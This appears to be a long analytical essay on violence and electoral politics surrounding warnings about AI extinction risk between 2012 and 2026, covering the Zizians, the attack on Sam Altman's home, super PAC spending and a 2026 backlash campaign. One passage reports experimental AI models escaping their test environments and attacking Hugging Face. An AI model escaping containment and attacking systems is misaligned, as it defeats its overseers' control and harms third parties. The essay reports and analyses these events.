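In December 2012, after a LessWrong member published a post about violence against real people, Yudkowsky proposed letting moderators delete such posts. His rule covered "asking about" violence as well as advocating it, but exempted hypothetical cases about aliens or runaway trolleys. His two main reasons were that talking about violence made it more likely and that it made the forum look bad.

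Much of the discussion concerned reputation. One member was sure that nobody there was "going to enact any of these thought experiments in real life", and thought the worst likely outcome was putting off the Singularity Institute's donors. This member joked that it must already be hard to raise money for an "apocalypse cult" that wrote fan fiction, without adding the word "violent". Another warned that outsiders might take the rule itself as a sign that the forum had a problem. Others were more troubled that the institute's supporters kept objecting to violence as bad publicity and seldom called it wrong.

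Members asked whether the rule would cover an earlier piece about a hypothetical bombing of the chip maker Intel, or a discussion of compelling an AI researcher "by all means necessary" to keep work from the military. They were told it would cover the discussion about the researcher. At least a few people had noticed that believing AI could be catastrophic might seem to justify force.

An anonymous member noted that in many countries, a person may legally shoot someone who is about to set off a bomb. The member argued that if somebody falsely says a button is connected to a bomb, and bystanders attack the person holding it, the speaker is partly responsible, even without having suggested violence. The member thought that people who made dramatic claims about AI projects, such as Yudkowsky, bore the same responsibility. One reply was that the institute had only said AI was dangerous, and that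 its critics had added the step from danger to violence to discredit that claim. People made almost the same two arguments in 2026, after a real attack.

### The Zizians

Some people from the early community became violent, though they did not attack AI companies. The Zizians were a small group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco area in the 2010s and adopted the community's ideas about AI and rationality. LaSota combined these with militant veganism and theories about the two halves of the brain. The group came to despise the field's institutions. In November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing masks and robes, disrupted a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation closely tied to MIRI. Police arrested all four.

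Investigators have linked six deaths to people in or near the group.

| Date and place | Who died | Criminal charges by August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a tenant, shot by her landlord, Curtis Lind, during an attack on him | Two other tenants charged over the attack |
| December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a member | None for the killings |
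| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder charged with murder |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut charged with Maland's murder |

In August 2025 federal prosecutors said they would seek the death penalty against Youngblut. Police in Maryland had arrested LaSota that February on charges including trespassing and weapons offences, but by August prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of the killings.

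None of the known motives involved stopping AI. Lind had been trying to evict tenants who owed him rent, and prosecutors allege that Snyder killed him to prevent him from testifying about the 2022 attack. The Vermont shooting began when agents stopped a car. Snyder did write an open letter to Yudkowsky from jail, but mainly urged him to stop eating animals.

The Zizians nevertheless count against the idea that obscurity kept the field safe. LaSota found these ideas through the small early community, well before ChatGPT, and some of the group's first targets belonged to that community. The belief that the fate of the world depends on a few people may have appealed to LaSota's followers, as it has to members of many other extreme groups. But most people who read the same blogs harmed nobody, and the case is little evidence of how the general public responds to warnings.

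### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after learning of a threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Members of the group had repeatedly blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. The company advised people leaving the building to take off their badges and avoid wearing its logo.

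Stop AI said the man, one of its founders, had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money. He had also renounced nonviolence, and the other member feared he might get a weapon and use it against people working towards superintelligence. Stop AI expelled him and alerted the police and the AI companies. He disappeared, and the police had not found him by early December. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt.

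Fear of AI was clearly central to the man's life, since he had helped start a group devoted to stopping it. But the only violence Stop AI reported was a fight about money, and the evidence of a threat to OpenAI is largely what others said he might do. Stop AI began in 2024, during the second wave of attention, so publicity is a more plausible cause of this case than of the Zizian case. Fellow activists raised the alarm about him.

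### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors say he told guards there he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Nobody was injured.

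Federal prosecutors allege that the man charged in the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). They charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. San Francisco's district attorney separately charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, according to Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026).

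Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not seeking that for now.

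His views are much better documented than those of the suspects in the earlier cases. The federal complaint quotes his writing on "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Local News Matters (2026) reports that officers found a document titled "Your Last Warning", in which he allegedly called for people to kill the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Online, he had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes how his tone hardened, from calling AI development "a race to the grave" to writing that it was "time to actually act".

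If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was probably his main reason for choosing Altman, as The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) also concluded. Psychosis would not rule that out, and it could explain why he turned to violence when almost everyone else who shared the fear did not.

He also seems to have followed an example from outside the AI debate. Before the attack, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, according to KRDO, an American television station. He meant Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. That killing had nothing to do with warnings of human extinction, so attacks on unpopular executives can happen without such warnings.

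The timing suggests he encountered the ideas after they became famous. He was a small child when the Singularity Institute debated its rule on violence. About two years before the attack, when he was roughly 18, he joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 to campaign for a halt to advanced AI development. This is the clearest known case of widely heard warnings about AI contributing to an attack.

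Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the firebombing. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi counted the incidents as one attempt at violence, and "potentially two". Without a known motive, the shooting is not evidence about fears of AI.

### Attacks with other motives

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks the firebombing belongs to a longer and mostly unnoticed rise in violence. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, lists several other incidents from around the same time:

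- In Indianapolis, a shooting on 6 April was reportedly connected to a dispute over building a data centre.
- Near Bourges in France, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment the same night and cut power to arms factories.
- In Rome, police detained a follower of Kaczynski's ideas who was allegedly planning terrorist acts and ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.
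- In Berlin, a group called Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged Tesla in 2024, burned power cables earlier in 2026 and left thousands of people without electricity.

These cases had little or no apparent connection with fears of human extinction. People object to data centres for their effects on local communities and the environment, and the French and German groups attacked power supplies and industry more generally. Lubrano thinks AI has become a target partly because it symbolises technological change, and partly because it raises fears about jobs, inequality and powerful institutions as well as survival. He notes that nobody has a complete database of anti-technology attacks, so his impression of a steady increase is hard to check.

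Some violence against AI companies would probably have happened without any warnings about extinction, because a company that builds a conspicuous and widely disliked technology will anger some people for other reasons. But somebody angry about a local data centre has no obvious reason to travel from Texas to California to kill the head of OpenAI.

### Who is responsible

After the firebombing, the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She said a man should not come close to losing his life over "differences of opinion". In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, called the attack the predictable result of an ideology "backed by billions" and spread by the media. He also described Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI member.

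PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disputes that description. The group said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its server in two years, held no role, and attended no events. Moderators had found no explicit call for violence in his messages, but had warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

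PauseAI has the better case on membership, since anyone could join the server. Tan's broader argument doesn't depend on membership, because a person can absorb an idea without joining anything. But he was wrong to treat the idea as belonging only to a fringe movement. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and according to eWeek, he responded to the attack by saying the fear was justified but the violence was not.

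"Predictable" is also too strong. If the Existential Risk Observatory's polling is even roughly right, tens of millions of Americans associate AI with extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Yet a very rare reaction becomes more likely as the audience grows. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 50 million people who hear a warning responds with serious violence. A forum with a few thousand readers would almost certainly never produce an attacker, but a campaign that reaches a whole country might produce several. This suggests that publicity carries a risk of violence that even careful and well-meaning speakers cannot fully avoid.

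Advocates answer that a warning can be true even if some people might misuse it. If AI could kill everyone, keeping quiet to avoid provoking a few unstable people would leave everyone else unable to prevent a far greater harm. This is a good argument against stopping the warnings, but it is less helpful in deciding how to phrase them. A speaker can describe a serious danger without claiming that extinction is certain, setting a date or presenting particular executives as murderers, and these choices could matter to a listener who is already close to violence.

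The self-defence argument from 2012 also has an answer. Shooting someone about to press a button stops the bomb, but killing one executive would not stop AI, because several companies and countries are building it and OpenAI would appoint a successor. Zvi says violence is ineffective and damages a cause more than anything else does, much as Ribeiro had said about nanotechnology. He adds that it would be immoral even if it worked, which addresses the complaint of LessWrong members who had heard too much about publicity and too little about right and wrong. Yudkowsky had also ruled out unlawful violence when he defended his TIME article in 2023.

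PauseAI also argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely. It says frightened people look for something to do, and without protests and petitions some would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The evidence for this is mixed. Stop AI gave its founder a nonviolent way to act and he apparently abandoned it, but other members knew him well enough to recognise the danger and report it. PauseAI's moderators had only a few dozen messages from a stranger, and could do little more than issue a warning. An active organisation may be better at spotting dangerous people than a public chat server, where people can read and post without anyone getting to know them.

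In its official response, quoted by KRDO, OpenAI said that society needs "a robust debating of ideas" and that there is no place for violence against anyone, whichever side they are on. It did not blame the safety movement. Some people online openly sympathised with the attacker, and one wrote that such attacks should happen every night. Lubrano recommends better protection for executives and researchers, but warns governments and companies against treating lawful critics as extremists. He thinks ignoring or repressing people with real concerns about AI would deepen their grievances and help extremists recruit them.

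## Election spending and the September 2026 campaign against safety advocates

Most of the conflict over AI in 2026 took place through ordinary politics rather than violence, and it had a much larger audience than in 2023. Super PACs for and against regulation spent more than $70 million on the November congressional elections. In September, a resignation at Anthropic started the most public argument so far about whether AI could end humanity.

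### The fight over state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the rules that worried AI companies came from the states. After California's SB 53, the most important was New York's RAISE Act, co-written by Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

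Companies that dislike state AI laws can fight them one at a time or ask Congress to override them all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so anyone who wanted a single national rule still needed a Congress willing to pass one.

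### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to help elect candidates who favored light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found it.

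Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge sum and using it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Much of the benefit comes from other politicians who see what happened and avoid becoming targets themselves. Bores, who was running for Congress in New York City, was an obvious choice to make an example of.

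According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost the primary in June.

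Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had reason to look for consolation after losing, but the super PACs' later behaviour supports his claim. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

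Leading the Future was also losing its donors. It reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide to Conway told a reporter that Conway regretted giving anything. Some of the group's later choices are hard to explain, such as spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin had reason to welcome the story, because they write for Transformer, which gets most of its money from a leading funder of AI safety and whose reporting helped start the revolt among OpenAI's staff. However, the donation figures come from public filings.

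The secrecy of some of this spending is a more serious complaint than its size. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes the money harder to trace. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not reply to a reporter who asked about it.

### The committees that favour regulation

When SB 1047 was before the California legislature, the bill's opponents were richer and better organised than its supporters. Two years later, the supporters of regulation spent more. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that favoured regulation and $27.9 million by those on the industry's side, as of 6 November. Both figures could rise, since the committees' final reports were not due until 3 December.

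Anthropic, the largest single source of funding, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the Public First super PACs, on condition that none of it be used for elections. That condition restricts election spending less than it seems to, because a donor who pays for a group's other work leaves it free to raise the rest of its money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave the super PACs $1 million. In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

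Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, cared less about working with both parties. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls them populists. They worried mainly about who controls AI and wanted politicians to see the industry's money as a liability.

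The writer Molly White's tracker puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats, but that total covers both sides, so headlines about the AI industry's millions can mislead. Cryptocurrency committees spent far more, about $170 million, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, although no one had warned that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction. An industry that fears regulation and has money to spend will fight elections anyway, so Leading the Future would probably have existed in some form even if the safety field had never mentioned extinction. But it might have chosen a first target other than Bores, whose law dealt with catastrophic risk.

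### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger about data centres with helping them. The table gives each network's general election record, based on Gage's account.

| Network | Main backers | General election record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
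| Public First | Anthropic (through the non-profit), Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Four Democrats won, four Republicans lost, one Republican won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent and said it was looking ahead to 2028.

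A candidate's party predicts these results better than support for regulation does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates in competitive races were Republicans, and so were all four of Public First's losing candidates. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. The populist groups' perfect record looks less impressive for the same reason. Their 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Gage also warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

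The cryptocurrency committees also did badly. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the following morning. Voters may have disliked technology money, or the money may have gone to the wrong party for that year.

The votes on data centres are clearer evidence because they did not depend on which party was ahead. Voters in ten states voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence.

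### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, eight weeks before the election, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some of them expressed more fear in private than to the press. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed nobody else would be careful. He wanted American labs to agree to slow down together, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

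The first post had 115 million views within a day, 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculates that this was 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it, but no earlier warning from inside a lab had spread nearly as widely.

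Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he could fairly say that he had nothing to gain from promoting the company. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon still held shares in OpenAI and had spent only four months at Anthropic. He also told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, though he feared it would have to if the race continued. His evidence, at least about Anthropic's conduct up to then, was therefore weaker than his first post suggested.

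Support from former colleagues made Coxon harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Some conservatives were suspicious from the start. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) pointed out that the warning coincided with a push for new regulations.

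Recent events had also made people more receptive to the warning. That summer, OpenAI had reported that experimental models escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI code and models. Coxon mentioned the attack in his posts. Leike had made a similar complaint in 2024, before anything like this had happened, and far fewer people saw it. This suggests that the warning spread because AI had become more powerful, although the approaching election and Coxon's blunt style probably helped.

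### Amodei's essay and the "hoax" posts

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He thought progress would still seem fast. He also wrote that investing in safety alone was no longer enough, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. When asked about Coxon, Amodei said he agreed with him much more than he disagreed.

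Amodei wrote that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and seeking regulation for its own benefit. Some of the new criticism was similar, and not all of it came from the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doubted that the industry could police itself. Amodei had suggested that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, monitor Anthropic much as regulators supervise banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of the same argument, that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties.

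Some safety researchers thought Amodei had asked for too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the proposal but complained that Amodei would not slow down unless others did. These were policy disagreements, and airing them in public could only help the field.

In six posts on Monday 14 September, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and grouped the idea that AI would destroy the world with climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He said the only guardrail America needed was a strong and intelligent president. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and called the technology's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Around the same time, the White House reposted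 a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Seven months earlier, the president's administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military, so the people he calls traitors have reason to take the word as a threat as well as an insult. A president may think a warning is wrong, but this goes beyond the opposition that a field with public ambitions should expect.

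### Tyler Johnston's study of the posts

Over the following two weeks, many accounts on X attacked people and groups who warned about AI. Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 of the posts and tried to work out who was behind them. He had a stake in the dispute, since he leads The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to search for keywords and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared per day. The lines of attack included describing effective altruism as a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. People had long made versions of these arguments, but all nine lines of attack rose sharply just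 after Coxon resigned.

According to Johnston, much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He names Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and two other political groups, Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) later reported that Innovation Council Action's directors included executives at the investment firm of David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI. Johnston also found busy accounts with no known connection to the industry, including some on the left whose owners dismiss fears about AI as hype. The links of a handful of others are uncertain, so his counts do not prove that a hidden network of paid accounts exists.

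The most useful part of the study is the timing of the attacks, which increased after a warning rather than a new product. National trends cannot show this. METR is an especially clear case because it has no model weights to steal and sells nothing that competes with Andreessen Horowitz's investments. It became a target when Amodei proposed giving it more responsibility, and Johnston also thinks the essay probably explains the interest in it.

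Johnston's method has several weaknesses. He searched for hostile keywords and chose accounts because they took part, so his counts cannot show how large the backlash was compared with the much wider conversation about Coxon, or with posts by people who agreed with Coxon. Posts of almost every kind about AI must have increased that week. The liability law category covers an ordinary policy argument, and including it makes the campaign look bigger. Many people with similar interests will also respond to the same news at the same time even if nobody organises them.

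Although it weakens his side's case, Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying hard to get warnings about AI in front of the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He complains that their accusers fit that description just as well.

### The critics' own case

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, gives the fullest version of the accusation. It describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety organisations publish alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give the testers more power. Some of the donors have also invested in the companies under test. The group thinks the same thing happened with disinformation experts, who claimed to be neutral and gained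 influence over what people could say online. It fears that whoever defines "safe" AI will control what AI systems tell the public. Four days earlier, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) had made the narrower charge that supposedly independent organisations depend on Anthropic's allies.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than they appear to. A few donors do provide most of the safety field's money, the largest of them invested early in Anthropic, and people at the labs, funders and testing organisations have close personal ties. Anthropic has spent tens of millions of dollars to promote regulation. On the other side, nobody disputes that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman paid for Leading the Future, or that the president's allies took part in the backlash.

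The critics infer that the warnings serve the donors' interests, but a person with a conflict of interest can still be right. Financial interest also doesn't explain some of the behaviour well. Coxon gave up shares and accused the company that the critics say benefits from such warnings. If regulation helped the leading labs, one would expect OpenAI's president, Brockman, to spend money promoting it, but he paid to prevent it.

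The critics have a better argument about METR. A tester that relies on a company for access to its models has a reason not to offend it, whoever funds the tester. Karpf, whose politics differ from the critics', reached much the same conclusion. Disclosure and legal powers would reduce the problem. The foundation weakens its case by adding that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which is irrelevant to whether METR's measurements are accurate.

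Reporting on who funds whom counts as opposition, as it did when Politico examined the fellows in Congress in 2023. The posts about cults and traitors fit the definition of a campaign to discredit, because they were meant to make readers dismiss the warnings before considering them. The same accounts often did both, so it is hard to separate legitimate criticism from the rest. METR, at least, was not silenced, and in early November it published an estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year.

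### The president's change of tone

On 4 October, three weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced a task force to study it, called the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. It also told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official from the dispute with Anthropic, to set up a way to report AI incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin.

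In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech he said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

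The president had moved from denying the danger to admitting that some of it was real, but he still rejected the laws that safety advocates wanted. He did not say what changed his position. It may have been public alarm, the attack on Hugging Face, the talks with China or the approaching election. The campaign against the safety groups did not keep loss of control off the government's agenda, since the task force was studying it within weeks.

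### What the polls measured

The best way to measure the effect of September would be to ask the same poll question in August and again in October. Johnston cites a similar comparison by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. But this only compares two increases, so if the earlier one was tiny, the later one could be small too.

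Pollsters who published their questions asked different ones, and got very different answers.

| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain, mid-2026 | Top two issues | 6% chose AI |
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
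| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

These numbers come from different kinds of questions, so they do not show that concern collapsed in October and then soared in November. Someone who must name a single issue will often choose the economy, as 22% did in the New York Times/Siena poll, while someone who rates each issue separately can call several of them major. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #85* that more voters gave such ratings to corruption and the cost of living. They include this caution even though their employer, the Center for AI Safety, would benefit from a bigger claim.

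*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) examined how the parties spent their money. AI and technology ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. In almost half of the most contested House races, the party's campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns pay for research into what persuades voters, so their use of the subject is reasonable evidence that it had some effect. However, most of the messages concerned electricity bills, jobs and tax breaks for data centres. The approach that Hibbard recommended in 2012 was now in use, mainly because the industry had started building near people's homes.

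### Harm and help in the same months

The attention of 2026 harmed the safety field in new ways. The president called the field's supporters traitors, and a small testing organisation faced a political campaign because a company had praised its work. Neither could have happened to the Singularity Institute, which was too obscure to attract a president's attention.

After three months, the benefits appear to have been larger. Advocates of regulation outspent Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, and his Republican opponent lost. The federal government began studying whether people could lose control of AI. Leading the Future's failure also fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because its money was most frightening before voters had heard of it, and the fight over Bores made both the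 super PAC and the subject better known.

Little of this has become law. Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to split over AI, because candidates with very different views won in November. Safety advocates were already arguing about whether to press every lab to stop or to keep the most careful ones ahead. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation that month, but Trump could veto a bill based on them.

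The most lasting damage may be to the field's standing with Republicans. Public First had tried to make AI safety a cause for both parties, but nearly all the Republican candidates it backed lost. Biden's executive order had already been revoked when the presidency changed hands. If voters and politicians come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, the next set of rules could be revoked too.
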